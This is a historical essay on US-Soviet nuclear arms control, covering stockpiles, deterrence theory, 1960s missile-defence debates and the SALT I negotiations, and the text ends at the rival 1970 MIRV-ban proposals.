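# US-Soviet Warhead Limits and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a Model for Restraint

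## Weapons, arsenals and the idea of arms control

From 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, negotiated a series of agreements that limited their long-range nuclear weapons and, for thirty years, their defences against missiles. The best known is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, under which each country left almost all of its territory undefended against the other's missiles. The reasoning was that a country without missile defences would pose less of a threat to its rival's ability to retaliate, so neither would need to keep adding weapons. Agreements on offensive weapons accompanied and outlasted the treaty, limiting launchers at first and deployed warheads later. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the last warhead limit expired in February 2026. Since 2023 some writers on AI policy have proposed agreements on advanced AI modelled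 on these treaties, and others have disputed the comparison.

### Warheads and the means of delivering them

A warhead is one nuclear explosive device. The two countries built three main ways of carrying warheads to each other's homeland. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land, usually in an underground silo. Its engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, after which the warhead coasts through space and falls on its target. The glossary to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, gives the minimum range of an ICBM as 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) flies in the same way but is launched from a tube in a submarine's hull. The third is the long-range bomber, which *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran,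 1997) defines as an aircraft with a designed operating radius of more than 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 kilometres).

A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a crew fires a missile. One launcher can hold a missile with several warheads. Early missiles carried only one, but both countries later fitted theirs with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile send warheads to separate targets. Each missile on an American submarine today carries four or five warheads on average and has room for eight, according to *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of New START's expiry in 2026. Bomber loads varied more. Norris and Cochran estimate that an American bomber on alert during the Cold War carried about 22 nuclear weapons on average.

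A state can therefore multiply its warheads without building new launchers, and a rival who counts silos by satellite learns little about how many warheads they hold. Treaty negotiators dealt with this through counting rules, which assign each missile or bomber a set number of warheads regardless of how many it carries. Historians of the arsenals face the same difficulty. American intelligence never knew exactly how many warheads the Soviet MIRVed ICBMs held, so Norris and Cochran used either the missile's capacity or the treaty number, though they thought it unlikely that every missile was fully loaded.

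Our World in Data's *Estimated nuclear warheads deliverable in first strike* (2025) defines strategic weapons as those designed for use away from the battlefield, against military bases, arms industries or infrastructure. Non-strategic weapons, also known as tactical or theatre weapons, have shorter ranges and include artillery shells and bombs for fighter aircraft. The distinction depended a good deal on convention. The arms limits of the 1970s did not cover American FB-111A bombers, which were part of the strategic war plan, but did cover several hundred non-operational B-52 bombers stored in Arizona. The Soviet side also wanted to count American weapons based near its borders, which NTI lists among the disputes that stalled the first talks.

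Another distinction is between weapons ready for use and weapons in storage. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) counts strategic warheads as deployed if they are on missiles or at heavy bomber bases. The military stockpile adds strategic warheads in reserve and non-strategic weapons, and the total inventory adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. At the beginning of 2026, the United States had about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads, a stockpile of 3,700 and a total inventory of 5,042. Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, a stockpile of 4,400 and a total inventory of 5,420.

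Deployed strategic warheads make up only a third of each country's inventory, and the US-Soviet and US-Russian strategic treaties limited only these weapons and their launchers. No treaty ever capped the whole stockpile. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) points out that the agreements did not cover non-strategic or non-deployed warheads and did not require either side to destroy any warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of shorter-range missiles, but it too left out the warheads. A country could store the warheads it removed from missiles to comply with a treaty, then put them back. Rapid expansion of this sort, whether by cheating or after withdrawal, is known as breakout.

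### The stockpiles from 1945 to 1986

The Soviet Union published almost nothing about its arsenal, so any history of the two stockpiles rests partly on estimates. The figures below come from a yearly table by Robert Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists. CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, reprinted the table as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The figures cover warheads of every range, both deployed and stored.

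| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 374 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 3,257 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 22,039 |
| 1966 | 32,040 | 7,089 | 39,129 |
| 1972 | 27,912 | 14,478 | 42,390 |
| 1978 | 24,826 | 25,393 | 50,219 |
| 1982 | 23,708 | 33,952 | 57,660 |
| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 | 69,401 |

The United States built up its arsenal first, at a peak rate that the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) estimates at about 5,000 weapons a year. The same study puts the Soviet Union six to ten years behind during the build-up. The American total peaked in 1966 and then gradually declined, while the Soviet total rose every year until 1986. In 1978 the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one, and the combined total passed 50,000.

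Small differences between sources can shift that date. The US government has since released its own yearly totals in *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), a fact sheet from NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads. It puts the American peak at 31,255 in 1967 and the 1978 figure about 400 lower than the one above. With these American numbers, the combined total crosses 50,000 in 1979.

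The peak is less certain. The Soviet figure jumps by 5,803 between 1985 and 1986, then changes in round thousands. The 1986 figure of 45,000 matches the one Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's minister of atomic energy, gave in 1993. A separate series, the Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998), estimates that 4,277 retired Soviet warheads were awaiting dismantlement in 1986, the first year for which it lists any. Part of the jump may therefore come from a change in what the estimate includes rather than a burst of production. The broad trend does not depend on the jump, since the Soviet stockpile was already about 60 per cent larger than the American one in 1985.

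The totals also don't show what the arsenals consisted of. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, which uses a slightly different series, splits the American stockpile by type. In 1964 nearly three-quarters of it, 22,723 of 30,751 warheads, was non-strategic. By 1986 the total had fallen to 23,254, but 14,481 of those were strategic, and the number assigned to ICBMs and SLBMs, which could reach the Soviet Union, had grown fivefold, from 1,557 to 7,988. The warheads' average explosive power also fell, from a peak of more than a megaton (a million tons of TNT) to a little over a fifth of that by 1997, according to the National Academy of Sciences study.

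The combined US and Soviet stockpile grew by about 27,000 warheads in the fourteen years after the two governments signed the ABM Treaty. This growth weakens the case for the treaty as a model of restraint but does not settle the question. Much of it was in areas the negotiators had not tried to limit, and nobody can know how large the arsenals would have become without the agreements.

### Second strike, first strike and the security dilemma

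For deterrence, the size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. An enemy who knows this has nothing to gain by attacking. A hundred missiles on hidden submarines may be enough for a second strike when a thousand on open ground are not, because the attacker could destroy the thousand before anyone fired them.

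Both countries worked hard to ensure that some of their nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack. They put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines, and they kept part of the force ready to launch at a few minutes' notice. The United States held about two-thirds of its working strategic forces on alert, by Norris and Cochran's account, including nearly all ICBMs and about 30 per cent of the bombers. Crews loaded the alert bombers heavily to get as many weapons as possible off the ground before Soviet missiles arrived. The Soviet Union kept more than 80 per cent of its ICBMs ready to fire within minutes, but only 15 to 20 per cent of its missile submarines at sea, and it kept no bombers on alert. Most Soviet submarines would have been in port and the bombers on their airfields during a surprise attack, so the missiles in silos were especially important to Moscow.

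A crisis becomes more dangerous when a second-strike capability is in doubt. Suppose each of two states could destroy most of the other's weapons by attacking first. Each knows that if war comes, the side that waits will lose most of its force on the ground. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives it a further reason to hurry. As the crisis worsens, firing first can begin to look like the less bad option, even to a government that would much prefer peace. Strategists call this condition crisis instability and describe each government's choice as "use them or lose them".

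The second source of danger, the security dilemma, works more slowly. A state acquires weapons to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure of their purpose and acquires more in response, and both end up less safe. Missile defence is the clearest nuclear case. A country may build a shield for protection, but the shield could also stop the few missiles its rival had left after a first strike, removing the ability to retaliate on which the rival's safety depends.

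A destabilising system is a weapon or defence that raises the reward for striking first or drives the rival to build more. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains how strategists applied this idea. They considered large, accurate ICBMs destabilising because these missiles could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos and were exposed to the same attack, a problem that MIRVs made worse. They considered missile submarines stabilising because an enemy could not easily find them. By the same reasoning, which reversed the usual view of offence and defence, missiles aimed at cities helped to keep the peace by making war unwinnable for both sides, while a shield over those cities could undermine it. Mutually assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other, whoever fires first.

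Some scholars doubt that weapons divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising ones, or that governments can tell which kind a rival is deploying. Interceptors, for example, help a country's second strike to survive if they protect a missile field, but may weaken the other country's second strike if they protect a capital. Other critics hold that nuclear weapons make war between great powers so plainly ruinous that the exact make-up of the arsenals hardly matters, in which case limits on particular systems achieve little. The historical record has not settled the argument. By the late 1960s, however, many experts and much of the public had come to regard missile defences and heavy, accurate ICBMs as dangerous in themselves, and this belief was what mattered for the treaties.

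### Arms control and disarmament

The theory of arms control grew out of these ideas. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave it three aims, which were to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Reducing the number of weapons is only a means to these aims, useful in some cases and harmful in others. Two countries with very small arsenals might be in more danger than two with large ones, since a few hidden missiles or one successful surprise attack could decide a war.

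Supporters of disarmament see weapons, and the industries and habits of thought that sustain them, as a cause of war. They want to reduce and eventually abolish the weapons, and may welcome a modest treaty as a step toward that goal. A supporter of arms control who follows Schelling and Halperin may instead prefer an agreement that lets both sides keep, or even build, the submarines that make retaliation certain.

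The three aims can also conflict, as they did in the ABM Treaty. Leaving cities undefended was meant to make war less likely and to spare both countries the cost of a race between shields and missiles, but it did nothing to make a war less destructive if deterrence failed. Accepting the bargain meant judging that the lower chance of war outweighed any lives a defence might have saved, and much of the later argument over missile defence is about that judgement.

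*The Purposes of Arms Control* lists advantage alongside disarmament and stability as a purpose of arms control, since a state may seek terms that bind its rival more tightly than itself. In the naval agreements between the world wars, for instance, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. The essay argues that successful agreements, including the ABM Treaty, have usually served several purposes at once. If so, two governments can sign the same limit for different reasons.

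A limit that treats both sides alike can fail when their arsenals are unequal. In January 1964, according to NTI, the United States proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of both countries' strategic nuclear offensive and defensive vehicles. The American stockpile that year was about six times the Soviet one, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal, which would have kept it behind.

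## The 1960s: why missile defence came to be seen as destabilising

In January 1964, the month the United States proposed its freeze, William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster suggested that both countries give up building large ABM systems, the networks of radars and interceptors for destroying missiles in flight. Nazarkin (2021), who quotes Dobrynin's memoirs, sums up the Soviet view at the time as a belief that defence is moral and offence immoral. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow, but its leaders signed the ABM Treaty in 1972.

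### How the first systems worked

An ABM system has to find a warhead, track it and intercept it within the half-hour that an ICBM takes to arrive. The US Army began work on its first design, Nike-Zeus, in 1955, and spending rose steeply after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, recounts the programme's history in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966. In 1959 the Army wanted 120 batteries of 50 missiles each, costing $13 billion to $14 billion. The radars turned mechanically to follow their targets, so a large attack would have overwhelmed them. The interceptor was slow, and crews would have had to fire it while the warhead was still in space with any decoys flying beside it. President Eisenhower refused to deploy the system. McNamara thought that if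 Eisenhower had agreed, the Army would have had to tear most of it out almost before it was working.

Its successor, Nike-X, used phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, without moving, and so can track many objects at once. It also had a much faster interceptor, Sprint, which could climb 80,000 feet (24 kilometres) in ten seconds. Crews could wait until the attack entered the atmosphere, where the air slows light decoys more than heavy warheads, and fire at the objects still falling fast. But a Sprint battery protected an area only about 25 miles (40 kilometres) in radius. An attacker could aim at undefended cities, or explode warheads on the ground outside a defended area and let the wind carry the fallout in. In 1965 the Pentagon therefore began developing Spartan, an interceptor with a range of more than 400 nautical miles (740 kilometres), designed to destroy warheads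 in space. About a dozen Spartan batteries could give the whole country some protection.

Engineers in the 1960s could not guide an interceptor accurately enough to hit a warhead directly, so both Spartan and Sprint carried nuclear explosives. Spartan exploded in space, where there is no air to transmit a blast, so it relied on X-rays, which heat the surface of a re-entry vehicle so suddenly that the outer layer boils off and sends a shock through the rest. McNamara gave its lethal range as five to ten miles against a hardened warhead and up to 100 miles against an unhardened one. Sprint exploded inside the atmosphere and relied mainly on neutrons, which pass through a warhead's casing and damage the nuclear material inside. In a full engagement, a long-range radar in the north would detect and track the incoming warheads, Spartans would destroy some of them in space, and Sprints would target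 those that got through.

The Soviet system around Moscow was cruder. McNamara described six complexes under construction, with a total of 96 launchers for a large interceptor that the Americans called Galosh. Galosh worked only at long range, and the system had no short-range interceptor like Sprint. It also relied on mechanically steered radars of the kind the United States had abandoned. American intelligence expected the system to cope with a small attack but not a heavy one.

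A second Soviet network, which the Americans called Tallinn, caused more trouble because analysts in Washington could not agree whether it was meant to shoot down aircraft or missiles. It turned out to be an air defence system, but in the meantime McNamara assumed in his planning that the Soviet Union would have ABM defences around its major cities by the early 1970s. He had already ordered MIRVs for the Minuteman III missile and speeded up the submarine-launched Poseidon as a hedge against a nationwide Soviet defence and Soviet multiple warheads. He forecast that in 1976 the United States would have 6,931 warheads on 1,683 missiles, an average of about four each.

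### Decoys, blackout and saturation

The best-known technical critique of these systems was "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems", which the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Both had worked on nuclear weapons and advised the government on defence. They argued that an attacker could defeat even interceptors that worked as designed, using devices much simpler than the defence.

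The first objection was that decoys could defeat the defence. In the vacuum of space, light and heavy objects travel along the same path at the same speed. An attacker can therefore release a cluster of metal-coated balloons with the real warhead inside one of them, or scatter clouds of fine wire that reflect radar waves to hide it. The X-rays from a Spartan interceptor might destroy several objects at once, but the attacker can spread them far enough apart that each requires a separate interceptor. If the defenders wait for the atmosphere to separate the balloons from the warheads, they can use only Sprint interceptors, which protect small areas.

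The second problem was radar blackout. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from the surrounding air, and the resulting cloud absorbs or bends radar waves. The defender's own interceptors would produce such clouds. An attacker could also create them by exploding its first few warheads, then send the rest in behind them. McNamara admitted in his memorandum that American experts did not know how many explosions it would take to blind the long-range radars. The two countries had run few tests at the relevant heights, and the test ban treaty of 1963 prevented any more. Higher radar frequencies would reduce the effect, but long-range radars cost more at higher frequencies.

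An attacker can saturate a missile defence simply by sending more warheads and convincing decoys than there are interceptors. Some warheads will get through, and the attacker can concentrate the attack on one city or on the radars that guide the whole defence. Garwin and Bethe thought these methods were within reach of any country able to build an ICBM, including China, which the United States was by then proposing to defend itself against.

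McNamara also raised a problem with the software, which was that programmers would have to anticipate every form an attack might take. Even the hundred or so test firings planned for the Pacific could not reproduce a large, sophisticated attack. Scientists who had advised three presidents shared these doubts. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists James Killian, George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Donald Hornig among those who met Johnson to discuss missile defence, and they advised against trying to defend the country from a Soviet attack.

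### A worked example

An invented example shows why strategists came to think a leaky defence could be dangerous. Suppose that countries A and B each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. A also has 100 interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of stopping one warhead. A will stop 70 warheads on average in any attack of at least 100.

| B's attack on A | Warheads fired | Stopped | Landing |
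|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 1,000 | 70 | 930 |
| Reply after A has destroyed 90 per cent of B's missiles | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| The same reply with three warheads on each missile | 300 | 70 | 230 |

The interceptors stop only 7 per cent of a full attack but 70 per cent of a reply from the few missiles that survive a first strike, so they are most useful to A if A attacks first. B's leaders can work out that they would land 930 warheads by firing first but only 30 if they wait until A has struck. In a crisis, both governments therefore have a stronger reason to strike first, even though A has added only interceptors.

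B can compensate for A's defence by putting three warheads on each missile. It cannot know in advance which 100 missiles would survive, so it has to refit all 1,000, and its arsenal grows to 3,000 warheads. If B then fires first, 2,930 warheads will land on A, nearly three times as many as when A had no defence. B's extra warheads also threaten A's missiles, since each of B's missiles can now attack three silos.

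These numbers exaggerate the danger in one respect. To destroy 900 missiles with 1,000 single warheads, A would have to fire all of them and miss only one time in ten. B could also protect itself without adding warheads. If it kept 300 of its original single-warhead missiles on submarines that A could not find, 370 would survive the first strike and 300 warheads would get past A's interceptors. The incentive to strike first therefore depends on how vulnerable the offensive forces are, as well as on the interceptors.

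Whether B can keep up depends on cost. A needs about 1.4 interceptors to stop one warhead (1 divided by 0.7). If those interceptors and their share of the radars cost more than B spends to deliver an extra warhead, B can cancel each addition to the shield for less than A paid for it. Decoys help B further. If B adds three decoys for every warhead and A cannot tell them from warheads, A would need nearly six interceptors per warhead. However, B's costs rise sharply if it has to buy ten missiles in silos for every one it expects to survive.

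McNamara's estimates for the real countries varied in a similar way, depending on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack. To offset an American ABM system with mobile ICBMs, the Soviet Union would have to spend $0.25 for every American dollar if the number was 22 million, $1 if it was 44 million, and about $1.67 if it was 66 million. The common claim that offence was cheaper than defence was therefore true only on some assumptions about what the other side needed for deterrence.

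### The action-reaction argument and the defence against China

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted a nationwide defence with Sprint batteries around 25 cities. McNamara called this Posture A and put its cost at about $10 billion. Posture B would protect 50 cities and cost about $20 billion. McNamara estimated how many Americans would die under each posture if a Soviet attack started an all-out war in 1976.

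| American defence | Deaths with no Soviet response to it | Deaths if the Soviet Union adds missiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | (no response needed) |
| Posture A | 15 million | 90 million |
| Posture B | 10 million | 75 million |

The last column allows for 200 extra Soviet mobile missiles against Posture A and 650 against Posture B. McNamara thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly respond, because he believed its leaders valued a second-strike capability as highly as American leaders did. If an American shield put that capability in doubt, they would build up their forces until they were sure of it again. Both countries would then have spent a great deal of money and ended up roughly where they started.

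McNamara made the argument public in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. In the excerpt reprinted as *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), he called this ability to retaliate an "assured-destruction capability". He said that four hundred one-megaton weapons would kill more than a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of its industry, and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. In a much-quoted passage, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), an essay by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, he extended the point about missile defence to nuclear build-ups in general. Whatever either country intended, he said, a build-up by one would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and this fuelled an arms race. Even the realistic possibility of a build-up could have that effect.

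In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a $5 billion ABM system to protect the country against China, which had tested a nuclear-armed missile the year before. Gwertzman (1967), in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls*, reported an official estimate that China would have 10 to 50 rudimentary ICBMs by the mid-1970s. These could kill five to ten million Americans without a defence and fewer than a million with one. The system might also stop a missile launched by accident and would partly protect American silos.

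The two halves of the speech can be reconciled, because a light defence could outmatch a country with a few dozen missiles and little money to build more, while the Soviet Union could afford to respond. McNamara had recommended much the same combination in his memorandum, which also proposed talks with Moscow. But he conceded in the speech that the grounds for a system against China were "marginal", and politics probably counted for at least as much. An election was a year away, and Time's *The ABM* reported a Washington joke that the system would defend Johnson against Republicans. The Joint Chiefs unanimously favoured deployment, and Congress had already voted about $168 million to prepare for production.

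McNamara warned that there would be pressure to expand the system into one aimed at the Soviet Union. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that the "thin" system would "be thick before long". McNamara had said in private that the pressure would come from cities without Sprint batteries, which would complain that their taxes were protecting New York and Washington. He thought a defence against the Soviet Union, once begun, would end up costing about $40 billion over ten years.

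The Army named the system Sentinel and began looking for sites, but the public reaction was the opposite of what he had expected. *Stopping Sentinel*, an account of the campaign against the system, describes how an opponent named Mack wrote to newspapers and city officials to find out where the bases would go. At least seven of the first ten locations were very close to population centres. Residents who had shown little interest in strategic theory objected strongly to having nuclear missiles near their homes.

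In March 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, revised the plan. His system, Safeguard, used the same missiles and radars, but its first task was to protect Minuteman silos. Under the theory that defending cities was dangerous, defending silos was more acceptable. McNamara had estimated that in the worst case a light defence would raise the number of Minutemen surviving a Soviet attack in 1974 from 90 to 280. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed the new plan too, calling it piecemeal. Soviet planners also had reason to be wary, because radars and long-range interceptors built to protect silos could become the first stage of a national defence.

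### Glassboro and the Soviet change of view

Three months before the San Francisco speech, Johnson had tried to interest the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in a limit on ABM systems. They met at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967, and Johnson brought McNamara to lunch to explain the idea. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a State Department summary, records Kosygin's reply that offensive weapons were the main cause of tension. He said he was still shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of a commercial approach to the problem.

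Kosygin had put the moral case more fully in London that February, according to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He asked his hosts what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that if all countries could perfect their missile defences, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind could live in peace, but that if they gave up defences, they would spend the savings on more offensive weapons.

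American officials tended to think that Kosygin had not followed the argument, and Gwertzman reported that he showed no interest in it at Glassboro. Yet in London he had said that he fully understood how defensive systems stimulated offensive ones, and that he did not want to build ABM systems because they were so expensive. At Glassboro he rejected a limit on defences alone, which is how he understood the American proposal. Johnson and McNamara told him several times that they meant both kinds of weapon. Kosygin replied that he would agree to consider them together, but he saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. He had a practical reason to insist on both, since stopping defences alone would have left the American lead in warheads untouched. That September, McNamara said the United States had three or four deliverable warheads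 for every Soviet one, as Wilson (1967) reported in *$5 Billion 'Thin' Plan Approved*.

The Soviet government had begun to reconsider before Glassboro. Roland Timerbaev, a diplomat who worked on the question, describes how in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense*, an extract from memoirs published in 2007. His superior at the foreign ministry, Kirill Novikov, had concluded that nobody could build an effective defence of Soviet territory and that trying would only provoke the Americans into adding offensive weapons. Around the start of 1966 the ministry asked the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, to order a review. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the chief advocates of the Soviet ABM programme, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times to ask how anyone could forbid defence. In March 1966 Moscow nevertheless told Dobrynin to explore limiting ABM systems and offensive weapons together.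 Foster, who had raised the subject two years earlier, was unenthusiastic about combining them.

Soviet leaders defended ABM systems in public until the summer of 1968, when Johnson and Kosygin agreed to announce talks on both offensive and defensive weapons. Timerbaev attributes the change to cost and to the futility of a defence that missiles with several warheads could overwhelm. The Soviet Union had also tripled its land-based missiles in little more than two years, Time reported in 1969, so a limit on both kinds of weapon would no longer keep it clearly behind the United States. Once the United States had decided to deploy its own system, with better radars and a faster interceptor, Moscow stood to gain by stopping it. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the talks until late 1969.

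### The case for defence, and Wohlstetter's challenge

Many Americans shared Kosygin's original view. A 1967 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal objected to a policy that left the country open to attack and trusted a deceitful enemy to behave rationally. Time reported that General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that a full ABM system might save 50 to 80 million American lives.

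Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, developed the argument in "The Case for Missile Defense", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969. He thought a government's first duty was to keep its own citizens alive, and that it was perverse to measure security by how many Russians the United States could kill. He later popularised the acronym MAD, for mutually assured destruction, as an insult. Brennan also supported arms control. He wanted both countries to shift spending from offence to defence and to limit offensive missiles, so that each could protect more of its people. This is compatible with the theory of deterrence. In the worked example, if both countries cut their forces to 100 single-warhead missiles and each had 100 interceptors, a full attack by either would land about 30 warheads instead of 1,000.

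The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Eugene Wigner argued for shelters as well as interceptors. A defence that lets some warheads through is much more useful if people are under cover, because each explosion then kills fewer of them. Wigner also worried that if the Soviet Union could shelter or evacuate its population and the United States could not, American threats to retaliate would carry less weight in a crisis.

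McNamara's own figures support this case more than he acknowledged. Even after the Soviet response, Posture B would have reduced American deaths from 100 million to 75 million. He did not consider that meaningful, but a government that could save 25 million people for $20 billion would need a strong reason not to. His reason was that the defence would lead the Soviets to build a larger arsenal without making war any less likely. He had also assumed that the interceptors would work well, which Garwin and Bethe disputed. Brennan's plan was difficult too, because it required both countries to cut their missiles while they were building defences, when each had the most reason to keep them.

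Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had done much to develop the idea of second-strike capability, attacked McNamara's general law in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, calling it a "portentous tautology". He argued that rivals obviously pay attention to each other, but if building more, building something different and doing nothing for five years all count as reactions, no evidence could contradict the theory. To be useful, it would have to predict the size, form and timing of a response.

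Wohlstetter found that the record did not fit the usual account, in which American planners exaggerated the Soviet threat and built too much, and the Soviet Union had to follow. Through most of the 1960s, he found, American forecasts had put future Soviet missile forces too low, and American spending on strategic weapons had been falling. McNamara's memorandum reported, for example, that within a year intelligence had raised its forecast for two new types of Soviet ICBM in service by mid-1968 from 300–360 missiles to 450–540. The stockpile totals do not look like a spiral either, since the American total was falling from 1966 while the Soviet total rose. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary who supported arms control, observed that the Soviet Union built up whether the United States did or not.

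These objections seriously weaken the idea that every build-up provokes a matching one, but they do less to weaken the narrower claim about missile defence, because American planning provides direct evidence for it. McNamara ordered MIRVs partly to get through Soviet missile defences, much of which turned out not to exist. Missile defence doesn't fully explain MIRVs, though, because multiple warheads were also useful for attacking more targets, and both countries kept adding them after the 1972 treaty had removed most of the defences they were meant to overcome.

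## 1969–1972: how limits on defence and offence were negotiated together

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki and Vienna for two and a half years. On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow that became known as SALT I: the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, and the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers. American officials had been arguing since before the talks began about whether to limit MIRVs, but neither agreement did so.

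### What each side wanted

The American missile force had stopped growing. According to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), the United States had 1,054 ICBMs, 656 SLBMs and 576 bombers in 1969. The Soviet Union had about 900 ICBM launchers in 1968, and a National Security Council staff analyst expected it to have between 1,100 and 1,500 by 1970. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted above all to stop the Soviet build-up. They worried most about the SS-9, a very large ICBM that might be able to destroy American missiles in their silos.

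Soviet leaders wanted to limit missile defences first. Garrity and Mahan point out in *Nixon and Arms Control* that this would have left Moscow free to keep modernising its missiles. It would also have stopped Safeguard, which had up to twelve planned sites and was far more ambitious than the system around Moscow. The Soviet delegation formally proposed a separate ABM agreement in December 1970. In 1967 Kosygin had refused to limit defences alone, but the Soviet Union was then well behind in missiles. Now that it was catching up, it had more to lose from a freeze on offence.

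Some American officials also wanted to agree on ABM limits first. They expected both countries to feel less need for new missiles once there were few interceptors to overcome. Nixon and Kissinger doubted this. They thought Safeguard was their only leverage for getting Moscow to limit its ICBMs, and they would lose that leverage by signing a separate ABM agreement.

Kissinger didn't share McNamara's view of missile defence either. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a memorandum of May 1969 in which Kissinger told Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest". A ban would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike, and Kissinger feared that a president who expected heavier retaliation would be less resolute in a crisis. Under the theory of stability, by contrast, a treaty ought to protect a secure Soviet ability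 to retaliate.

### Why the MIRV ban failed

Gerard Smith, who headed both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American delegation, proposed a much broader agreement in the spring of 1969. Under his "Stop Where We Are" plan, the two countries would freeze their launchers and ban ABM systems and MIRVs. Smith warned that leaving some weapons out would merely "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kieninger (2016) adapts this phrase for the title of his history of the episode, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

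Smith's agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each SS-9. Four hundred of these missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, far more than Safeguard's few hundred interceptors could stop. The forecast persuaded several of Kissinger's own staff. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary and a strong supporter of Safeguard, agreed in June 1969 that a MIRV ban would serve American interests, but had changed his mind by September. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium on testing would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections of a treaty.

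To verify a MIRV ban without on-site inspections, the two countries would have had to stop testing before either had a reliable weapon. Each side's radars could observe the other's MIRVed missiles during test flights as they released their warheads one after another, adjusting course in between, but satellites could not count the warheads once a missile was in its silo.

In a March 1970 memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, the State Department accepted this reasoning. It concluded that Moscow would almost certainly refuse random inspections of deployed missiles, so a ban would have to rest on stopping flight tests. The department wanted to stop tests of every kind of multiple warhead and confine other missile tests to agreed ranges, with advance notice. It believed that Soviet testing had not yet gone too far for such a ban to work, but the Defense Department disagreed.

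The United States was further along with MIRVs, which it had begun testing in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven Minuteman missiles with them and scheduled 21 more tests for the following year. Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium, and the Senate later voted 72 to 6 for his resolution for an immediate suspension of new strategic deployments. Nixon continued the tests and forbade Smith to raise MIRVs in Helsinki. The Soviet delegation didn't raise them either. Smith thought it might be waiting for Congress and the public to force the subject onto the American agenda.

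When the talks moved to Vienna in April 1970, each side proposed a MIRV ban that the other was almost certain to refuse.

| Proposal | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The American version would have let the United States build and store a weapon it had largely finished testing, while barring Soviet engineers from testing one. The Soviet version would have stopped American production while Soviet engineers caught up. Without inspectors, the United States also could not have checked what Soviet factories were making.

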